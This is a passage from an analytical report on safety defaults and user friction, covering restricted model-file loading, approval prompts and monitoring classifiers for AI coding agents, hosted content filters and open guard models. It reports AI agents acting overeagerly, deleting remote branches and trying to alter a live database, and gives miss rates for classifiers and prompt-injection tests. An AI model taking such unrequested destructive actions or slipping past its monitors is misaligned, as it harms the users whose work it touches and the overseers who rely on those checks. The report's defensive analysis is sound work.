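Kellas and colleagues estimated how often this choice would arise. Of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, they could examine 1,426. Without running the files, they listed the functions that each one called. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Many of the missing functions came from widely used software, including Hugging Face's transformers library, so their presence did not indicate an attack.

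The failures were concentrated in a few libraries. In a separate test, the researchers tried the restricted loader on 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries. It loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none of the 95 models from the other four. Users of the first 12 would never notice the restriction, but the maintainers of the other four had to change their file format, get users to approve extra functions or switch the protection off.

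One of the four was flair, a library for analysing text. Its maintainers made its loading function switch off PyTorch's restriction so that their models would keep working. The new default therefore doesn't protect people who load a flair model in the recommended way, and they probably don't know that the library has opted out for them. Counting the people who have installed PyTorch 2.6 would thus overstate uptake of the restriction.

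The new default also does not protect people who have not upgraded. SemanticDiff's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* describes a repair to Hugging Face's training code in January 2026, a year after the release. One part of the code had relied on a safeguard that did nothing with earlier versions of PyTorch, so the repair explicitly turned on restricted loading. In 2025 PyTorch also disclosed a flaw in the restricted mode itself that had allowed a malicious file to run code in versions before 2.6.

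### When users have to judge for themselves

Users who load files without restrictions can still scan them for suspicious functions before opening them. Hugging Face scans the pickle files on its site and displays the results, but leaves users to decide what to do.

The scanner warned that some functions in one flair model, which had over a million downloads, needed attention. Kellas and colleagues went through the model's steps by hand, then read flair's source code to check that the steps belonged there, and established that the model was harmless. Few users would do this for every model they download.

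Such warnings are common. Among the new models that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 of 8,859 scanned files "caution", about one in three, and 21 "unsafe". All 21 "unsafe" files were harmless. The researchers added 685 harmless files for which Hugging Face had no result. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of these 706 files (25.1%). This was not a random sample, so the rate could differ across the whole site. But a user who sees a warning on every third file and never comes to harm will probably stop reading the warnings, as Herley's web users did with certificate warnings.

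### Rules made to fit each library

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, is also a restricted loader, but it gives each library its own list of approved functions. It builds each list by analysing the library's source code to find out what the library's models can contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model made with that library, PickleBall allows only what is on the list.

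If a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and continues loading. It stops with an error only if the model later uses the placeholder. This prevented failures in 12 flair models that contained records left over from training, which aren't needed for analysing text.

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's restricted loader. Both blocked all 84 malicious files in the test. PickleBall increased loading time by a median of 1.75%.

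The equal score against malicious files doesn't prove that the two loaders are equally strong. Earlier researchers had found nearly all of the 84 files on Hugging Face, and the files' creators had no reason to try to get past PickleBall. PickleBall's lists are also much longer than they need to be. The flair models in the test referred to 34 outside components, but PickleBall's list for flair allows 1,186. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine approved functions into something harmful. They knew of no such attack on either loader, but a longer list gives an attacker more functions to combine.

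Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what deployers would otherwise do. A strict loader that flair's maintainers have switched off protects none of flair's users. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, so the maintainers could plausibly leave it on, and even somewhat weaker protection would then be a large improvement for those users. But it loaded only 15 of 51 models for the current version of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. PyTorch loaded none, but a maintainer whose users can't open most of their models would surely switch off PickleBall too.

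Producing the lists also takes work. Generating one took a median of 14 seconds, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand so that their analysis could read it. They propose that each library's maintainers generate a new list with every release and distribute it with the software, so that users don't have to. The maintainers would then have a recurring task to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people.

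## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. An agent that asks permission for each action interrupts the programmer all day, nearly always over something harmless, whereas a restricted file loader interrupts its user only when a file needs something unusual. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally read files freely but asked before almost every edit or command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions only a few exceptions, for harmless commands such as `echo`, which prints text.

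Approval prompts guard against several kinds of error. Agents sometimes do more than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes incidents from the company's log in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server, and another tried to alter a live database. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file (prompt injection).

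A user who reads every prompt has a chance to stop all of these, and has good reason to try, since the files at risk are usually their own or their employer's. Externalities therefore explain little of users' reluctance to keep the prompts on.

### How users wore the prompts away

Users accepted 93% of prompts according to the March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they read some of what it shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and few of those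 reasons involve danger.

The settings users chose are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these percentages are of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

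Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second step is much milder, because a user who exempts a single command still sees prompts for the rest. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a clearer sign of how often users turn prompts off. Some of those sessions may still have been protected by an isolated container, the only place where Anthropic recommends bypass mode.

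The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work when a mistake develops slowly, but a user has no time to step in when a command deletes a database in a second.

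The study doesn't show that experience itself made people more trusting. Manual approval was the default, and Anthropic acknowledged that part of the rise may reflect users changing the settings to suit themselves (reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach their 750th session.

OpenAI noticed similar habits among its own staff, who use its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that the friction of approving commands makes users less safe, because frustrated users switch to settings with hardly any protection.

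### The sandbox and the classifier

In October 2025 Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code, which restricts the agent's commands to chosen folders and websites. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on anyone judging a command correctly. Within them, the agent can work with far fewer approval prompts. But Anthropic's March post calls the sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer don't fit within its limits. The sandbox also doesn't block harmful actions within those limits, so an agent with permission to write to a project folder can still ruin the project.

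Anthropic's two posts don't include adoption figures for the sandbox. But a quarter of sessions still started in bypass mode eight months after the sandbox's release, so it had not satisfied everyone who wanted fewer prompts.

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and users can start using it without any setup. A second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit the current project without review, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about only the actions the first flagged, and allows those it classifies as harmless.

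Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic accepted somewhat weaker protection in exchange for much less friction. The size of the loss is uncertain because the classifier's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, of which it missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In a larger test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

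The remaining false positives also bother users less than prompts do. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Google's limit on false positives in code review checks is far looser, at 10%, but a person has to deal with each of those warnings.

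In March, Anthropic described auto mode's 17% miss rate as a big improvement for people who used bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. So whether auto mode was safer than the old default depended on how carefully people read the prompts.

### How many dangerous commands people caught

Anthropic's August post reports an experiment on this question. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

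Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

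| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have brought back all the prompts.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Since they missed about five in six even early on, fatigue that built up during the session explains only a small part of the result. Testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

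The decline could also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures don't show how any one person changed after 50 prompts. Those who had already got through 50 may have clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic ran this study on a product it was about to make the default, and several features of the design probably favoured the classifier. The testers' own files were not at risk, and most people would look harder at a command that could delete their work. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The study used clearly dangerous commands and may have included few cases like that, so 89% could overstate how well the classifier does on ordinary mistakes. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the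 classifier blocked during the study.

However, these problems can't easily explain such a large gap. If real users caught the commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only 54% of them. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

The study compares the classifier with how people usually respond to approval prompts, not with careful review. To match the classifier, a person would have to catch nearly nine out of ten of these commands, even late in a long session. Some people can probably do that for a short piece of important work, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The old default required the same care dozens or hundreds of times a day. It was nominally stricter than auto mode because a person had to approve every command, but in use it seems to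 have stopped far fewer dangerous ones.

Asking people to think harder may help less than hoped. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The decisions studied often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that even experts making a considered decision may not provide a very independent check.

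### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

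These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual review because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better. The comparison agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence.

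Tests with simulated attacks are less affected by users' choices. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately hard, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier's help. The same test shows the benefit of a second model more clearly in Codex. Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, from 19.03% with no restrictions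 to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test in July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

### From opt-in preview to default

Auto mode began as an opt-in preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) warned that it might slightly increase cost and delay because the classifier requires extra computation. Auto mode became available to individuals on the Pro plan in May, through other companies' cloud services in June, and generally on 10 July.

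On 7 August Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and Team plans for the classifier. A week later it made auto mode the default for new sessions on those plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise customers and customers using the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

The default has since spread to these customers. Interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. This applies from version 2.1.283, which was in use by late September, when Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, confirmed the change in November. Claude Code still starts in manual mode in organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American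 health privacy law, and when a program runs it without a person present. In unattended runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

Unlike the other defaults, auto mode gives most users less to do. When Microsoft turned on its extra login check, it added work for customers, and it was unclear how many would accept it. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so few users have reason to go back to manual approval for convenience.

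The users who would gain most from a new default may be the hardest to reach, because it applies only to those who haven't chosen a setting. Someone who has set Claude Code to start in bypass mode stays in that mode, although users on the individual and Team plans get a one-time offer to switch. The default therefore mainly moves people out of manual approval. That helps those who were approving prompts without reading them, but may leave the few careful reviewers with weaker protection than before.

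Auto mode does more for users who kept manual approval but wrote broad exceptions to it. It ignores rules that would let almost any command run, so the classifier checks those commands. The rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again if the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic can restore the check because the classifier, unlike a prompt, doesn't interrupt the user each time.

Anthropic published its August figures before the default changed, so they can't show how many users kept the new default. It also removed the charge in the same month, which would make it hard to separate the effects of price and default. Anthropic found that Team and Enterprise users who had already adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, but people who produce a lot of code have more reason to adopt it.

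By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and its linked copies, and it may block an employee from sending files to the company's own storage. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to list the storage, websites and code projects they trust. At Gusto, about 10% of one team's sessions since mid-May had included a block. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

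Some users also keep auto mode but manually review the few actions that directly affect other people. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses it for all the code he writes but approves each action himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stopped it from approving emails and chat messages.

### Codex starts with a sandbox

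OpenAI's Codex has the same protections as Claude Code, but Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on. According to a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with network access turned off. The agent can usually change files only in the current project, and has to ask before it does anything outside those limits.

The default sandbox removes most approval prompts, but the remaining ones still annoy users. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues base on Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720, many of them routine network requests, would each have interrupted the user.

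With Auto-review, a second agent decided on those 720 requests, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. OpenAI notes that Auto-review doesn't check routine actions inside the sandbox, so for those the user depends on the sandbox's limits and on the agent itself.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 83% of real ones in March. These figures don't show which system is stronger, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that its staff had approved. This suggests that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that staff would approve, but it is a poor measure of correct decisions if the staff approved requests without reading them.

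OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 as an optional feature. In the May documentation, the user was still the default reviewer and could choose a Full Access setting with neither sandbox nor prompts. OpenAI is stricter with its own employees. *Running Codex safely* shows company settings that turn on Auto-review and allow only sandboxed modes, so staff who are tired of the remaining prompts can't switch to Full Access.

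## Content filters for developers who build on AI models

A content filter checks users' messages to an AI model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use the hosting provider's filter or add its own. The filter often protects people outside the company, whereas auto mode mainly protects the files of the programmer who turns it on. A filter on a homework app protects the children who use it, and a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions also protects people who don't use the app.

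### Three providers, three defaults

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer filters with the models they host, but the amount of filtering they apply by default differs widely.

| Provider | Filters by default | What a customer does to turn them off | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini API) | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Nothing (a setting turns them on) | Fixed blocks on a few severe harms |
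| Microsoft (hosted OpenAI models) | On, at medium severity | Applies for approval, which few customers can do | Blocks on high-severity content, unless Microsoft approves their removal |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | None until the customer creates one | Stops naming the filter in its requests | Amazon's abuse detection, which may be automated |

All three also host models whose own training makes them refuse some requests, and a customer can't switch that off with a filter setting.

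Microsoft is the strictest. Its filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that the filters block medium and high severity content by default, in both prompts and answers. Any customer can change the threshold, for example to block only high severity. To turn a filter off, or to make it label content without blocking any, a customer must fill in a form and get Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and other customers currently have no way to become managed customers.

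A customer with too many false positives can therefore loosen the filter without removing it, which Microsoft's security defaults for sign-ins don't allow.

Microsoft gives customers more control over its other filters. The filter for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) is on by default, but any customer can turn it off. The filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default. In some situations, customers must keep the filters for copyrighted text and code on to stay covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend them against copyright claims. These filters mainly benefit copyright holders, but the promise gives customers their own reason to use them.

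Amazon Web Services (AWS) leaves the most work to the customer. On Bedrock, its service for hosted models, a filter is part of a "guardrail" that the customer has to build through a process described in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The customer chooses how strictly to filter each of six categories, such as violence and insults, and can add banned words or topics. A bank might ban requests for illegal investment advice. The customer then tests a draft, saves a version and puts its identifier in the requests the product sends to the model. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer pays for each type of filter it uses, on top of the charge for the model.

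The charge for filtering is now small. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% price cut for content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so a 600-character question with an 1,800-character answer uses three units. Filtering a million such exchanges would cost $450, down from $2,250. But the customer still has to build and test the guardrail.

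In April 2026 AWS gave customers a way to impose a guardrail on their own staff. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a policy that applies one guardrail, which individual teams can't change, to every request from an organisation's accounts. As with Snowflake's setting for requiring MFA, one cautious administrator can now protect a whole company, but someone still has to choose to turn the policy on.

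### Gaps in a filter that is on

If Microsoft's content filter is down or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The customer can find out only by checking for an error message in the response. This reduces friction because a filter fault doesn't take the customer's product offline, but the protection can lapse without users noticing.

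Agents create another gap. When a customer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. A company could set a strict filter on its model, build an agent with a looser one, and wrongly assume that both apply.

The instructions can also be misleading. A newer Microsoft page appears to have two labels reversed. It calls the threshold that flags content of low severity and above "least restrictive", although it blocks the most, and calls the threshold that flags only severe content "most restrictive". A customer who relied on these labels to choose the strictest filter would get the weakest one.

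### Google's move from on to off

In July 2024, Google's filters blocked content by default in every adjustable category if it had a medium or high probability of being unsafe. That September, Google released new versions of its Gemini 1.5 models with the filters off by default. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that this would let developers "determine the configuration best suited for their use case". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, called it "a welcome change".

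Turning filters off by default in the new models gave customers little new freedom, because they could already choose their own settings, including one that blocked nothing. The change mainly affected customers who had never opened the settings. They went from filtered to unfiltered when they moved to the new models, without making a decision. If defaults work for filters as they do for automatic enrolment in savings plans, many of these customers will have kept the new default, just as they kept the old one.

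Google's *Safety settings* now gives a different reason for having no filter by default. It cites "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the model itself avoids enough harmful content that most products don't need an extra filter. An older version of the page described medium blocking as suitable for "most use cases" and advised customers to change it only if they consistently needed to. The current page gives nearly the same advice for having no filter.

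The newer reason could be right. If a model refuses nearly everything its filter would block, the filter adds false positives and little protection. But the page gives no figures for how much harmful content reaches users with the filters off, and customers can't easily measure this themselves. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the version of the service for larger organisations, says that "Off" also stops the filter from returning its scores. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it. Microsoft similarly requires approval for its label-only mode. Website operators, by contrast, can test a Content Security Policy in report-only mode without approval before they enforce it.

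Every Gemini model has some protections that customers cannot turn off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms they cover. Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks are opt-in. This split fits companies' incentives, since a company has its own reasons to keep abuse and pornography out of its product but less reason to prevent an attack on strangers.

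The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the policies of six AI companies in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). It recommended that providers turn filters on by default and require companies building on their models to use them. All six offered safety tools, and at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered them free. Only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its protections before allowing the change.

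### Tools that a company adds itself

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no provider to filter for it. It can add an open tool, which costs nothing to download but takes work to run. The work differs among four well-known ones:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model that classifies prompts and answers against a list of risks. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) notes that Meta based the first version on Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the next two on Llama 3. The company therefore has to host a second language model. At two bytes per parameter, a version with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory.
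- ShieldGemma, from Google, is another language model to host, based on Gemma 2. It comes in several sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, and the company has to choose how confident the model must be before the product blocks something.
- NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA, is a framework for writing rules about what a chatbot may discuss. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) explains that it has its own programming language, Colang, which someone at the company has to learn.
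- gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, reads a policy that the company has written and reasons about whether the content breaks it. The company can change the policy without retraining the model, but has to write a good one and pay for the reasoning. The smaller of its two versions has about 20 billion parameters.

Developers who use NeMo Guardrails have to keep updating its rules. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), IBM's paper about its own competing tool, explains that NeMo turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looks for the closest stored examples. Suppose a bank wants its chatbot to avoid investment advice and stores the example "Which shares should I buy?" A customer's question about whether gold is safer than cash may not be close enough to trigger the rule, so the bank has to keep adding examples as it finds questions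 the rule misses.

Reasoning models such as gpt-oss-safeguard may apply a company's own rules better. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guard models trained to reason gave better results on custom policies, although their written reasoning could contain errors. Some of the benefit apparently remained when a model answered without writing out its reasoning, which would avoid the delay that writing it adds.

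### Choosing a threshold

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, show how a threshold works in their own tool. The guard model reads a message and gives one score, *s*, to the word "safe" and another, *u*, to the word "unsafe". The tool converts these into a probability that the message is unsafe:

*p* = e^*u* / (e^*s* + e^*u*)

The tool blocks a message if *p*, the probability that the message is unsafe, is at or above the threshold. Suppose a novelist asks how a character might poison a rival, and the model gives "safe" a score of 2.0 and "unsafe" 1.6. Then *p* is about 0.40, so the tool blocks the question at a threshold of 0.3 and allows it at 0.5. The developers of a children's app and of a site for crime writers could reasonably choose different thresholds, but each would need examples from their own users to know where to set one.

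Published test results are a poor substitute for those examples. Wang and Li compared guard models by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful messages caught. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.5 out of 100 on one set of English prompts and 53.8 on another. Wang and Li point out that these test sets define harmful content inconsistently, so a model can do badly because its definition differs from the test's. A newer version isn't necessarily better either. Llama Guard 4 averaged 72.4 on the English prompts, against 76.2 for Llama Guard 3. Wang and Li's own tool scored highest, at 87.1, but independent testers might rank the tools differently.

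### Delay and false positives

A filter's delay depends mostly on the size of the model it uses. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured delays of about 0.04 seconds for a small classifier, 0.26–0.28 seconds for a moderation service, and 0.97 seconds for GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, acting as a filter. Wang and Li report that 95% of their tool's checks finish within 0.27 seconds. These figures are from 2025, and newer models and chips may be faster.

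A company that used GPT-4o to check the question and then the answer would add nearly two seconds to each exchange. It could hide some of the delay by checking the question while the main model starts to answer. The delay from checking the answer is harder to hide, because chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, and a filter that needs the complete answer makes the user wait for all of it. Microsoft offers a streaming mode that checks the answer in pieces.

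The share of a filter's flags that are wrong depends on what users send as well as on the filter. DeLuca and colleagues tested a detector for content about self-harm. On a test set with many harmful examples, 96% of its flags were correct. On material that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source AI project, only 30–38% were correct, even though the detector wrongly flagged just 0.2–0.3% of harmless text.

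Self-harm content was so rare in the submissions that a tiny error rate on harmless text produced more flags than the real cases did, even though the detector had not got worse. The percentages for submitted questions are consistent with about 27 flags, eight correct and 19 wrong, among roughly 6,000 questions. The detector caught every harmful question, but there were so few that this is weak evidence it would catch nearly all such content elsewhere.

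This detector would far exceed Google's 10% limit on unhelpful code-checking warnings. It was still useful at InstructLab because a team of about ten people reviewed the flags and nobody lost access to anything. A commercial chatbot usually blocks a flagged message immediately. With a million harmless messages a day, a 0.3% false positive rate would wrongly block 3,000 of them. A coding agent in auto mode can usually work around a block, but a chatbot's user just sees an error.

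Some businesses have far more false positives than this because their ordinary work involves sensitive subjects. In *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS gives the examples of police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes about patients in crisis, and moderators reviewing abuse. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't distinguish these users from malicious ones, and advises customers to test several models on their own material. A provider whose model refuses too often can therefore lose the customer to another provider on the same platform.

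The default settings cause trouble for less specialised businesses too. In December 2025, a company complained on Microsoft's support forum that its customer service bots could not process valid customer information. Varshney (2025), a Microsoft moderator, replied that the default filters can block legitimate messages. People usually post on support forums when they have problems, so this case doesn't show how common such problems are.

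### Stable Diffusion's removable safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that others could download and run on their own computers. The software included a safety checker that was on by default. It compared each generated image with a list of unwanted concepts. If the match was too close, Hugging Face's version returned a black rectangle instead of the image.

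The checker was a separate component, and the image generator worked just as well without it. Programmers using Hugging Face's library could remove it by adding `safety_checker=None` when loading the model, and the library only printed a warning. But most people making pictures at home didn't write code. They used programs that others had built around the model, and some of the most popular, including AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, generated images without the checker. Their users, like those of the flair library, never had to decide whether to turn the protection off.

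These programmers had little reason to keep the checker. It used extra memory, and when it blocked a harmless image, the user had waited for nothing. Users also couldn't look up what it blocked, because its developers had published the list of concepts only as numbers. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the list in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that the checker looked only for sexual content, so even where it ran, it didn't block other harmful images, such as violent ones.

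Google and Microsoft can keep a few content blocks in place for every customer because each request passes through their computers. Stability AI had no such control once people had downloaded its model. A default filter can still protect people who use the official software, but the developers of popular programs built on the model effectively set the default for everyone else.

### How many products run a filter

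There appears to be no good public figure for the share of AI products that run a hosted or open content filter. Each obvious way to measure it has a serious problem. Researchers could search public code for guard models, but most commercial products keep their code private, and a filter that is on by default may not appear in the code. A survey could ask companies, but a respondent may not know whether the filter is set to block anything. An auditor could send harmful requests to finished products, but a refusal might come from the model's own training instead of a filter.

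Download counts are easy to find but are a poor measure of how much guard models are used. A start-up whose servers download a guard model every time they restart, 200 times a day, would generate 6,000 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads the same model once, stores a copy and uses it to check millions of messages would generate one. Researchers who download Llama Guard to compare it with their own tool add to the count without protecting anyone. Customers who use a guard model through a hosting company may not add to the count.

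The providers could give much better figures, since they can see which settings their customers use. Microsoft has published how many organisations kept its login check after it became the default. If Microsoft published the same figure for its content filters, and Google published the share of Gemini customers who turn on any filter, the figures would show whether the two companies' opposite defaults produce opposite results.

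A few accounts describe individual deployments of open tools. DeLuca and colleagues report that IBM has run OneShield internally since late 2023, typically on thousands of requests a day. On InstructLab, it checked more than 1,200 proposed contributions, and reviewers confirmed possible violations in 8.25% of them. This shows that a company will run a filter it built itself, but persuading a reluctant deployer to adopt someone else's is much harder.

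### What goes with adoption of open safety tools

The closest systematic evidence concerns benchmarks, sets of tests for measuring a model's safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 papers from November 2022 to November 2024 that introduced benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination (false statements by a model). Two researchers independently tried to run the code for each, with a four-hour limit for setup and repairs.

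Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes, and only 16% had flawless installation instructions. The most common problems were mismatched versions of other software and references to folders that existed only on the original developer's computer. Even when the code ran, setting it up and completing the test took about two hours on average. Both testers were doctoral researchers with a powerful server, so a busy engineer at a small company might well give up sooner.

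Chu and colleagues then looked for what the widely adopted benchmarks had in common. They acknowledge that nobody records which benchmarks people use, so they relied on citations per day since publication and on GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to follow. Papers whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations than papers with no available code, but papers whose code needed repairs did not. Code quality, as assessed by standard measures, made no detectable difference.

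A paper's citations per day correlated strongly (0.71, where 1 is a perfect match) with its best-known author's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. Well-known researchers may get more attention for the same work, or they may do better work. Chu and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

The result about working code is weaker than it first looks. The significant difference was between code that ran and no code at all. The study found no clear difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs, the comparison that would best show the effect of friction, but a sample of only 31 papers could easily be too small to detect one. Citing a paper also takes a researcher almost no effort, whereas a company that adopts a filter has to pay for it and put up with its mistakes every day.

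Even so, the findings suggest listing the exact software versions a guard model needs and asking someone outside the team to install it on a clean computer before release. This takes perhaps a day and removes a problem that deployers would otherwise run into before they could see how well the filter works.

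## Misuse classifiers and filtered training data: lowering the cost of a strong safeguard

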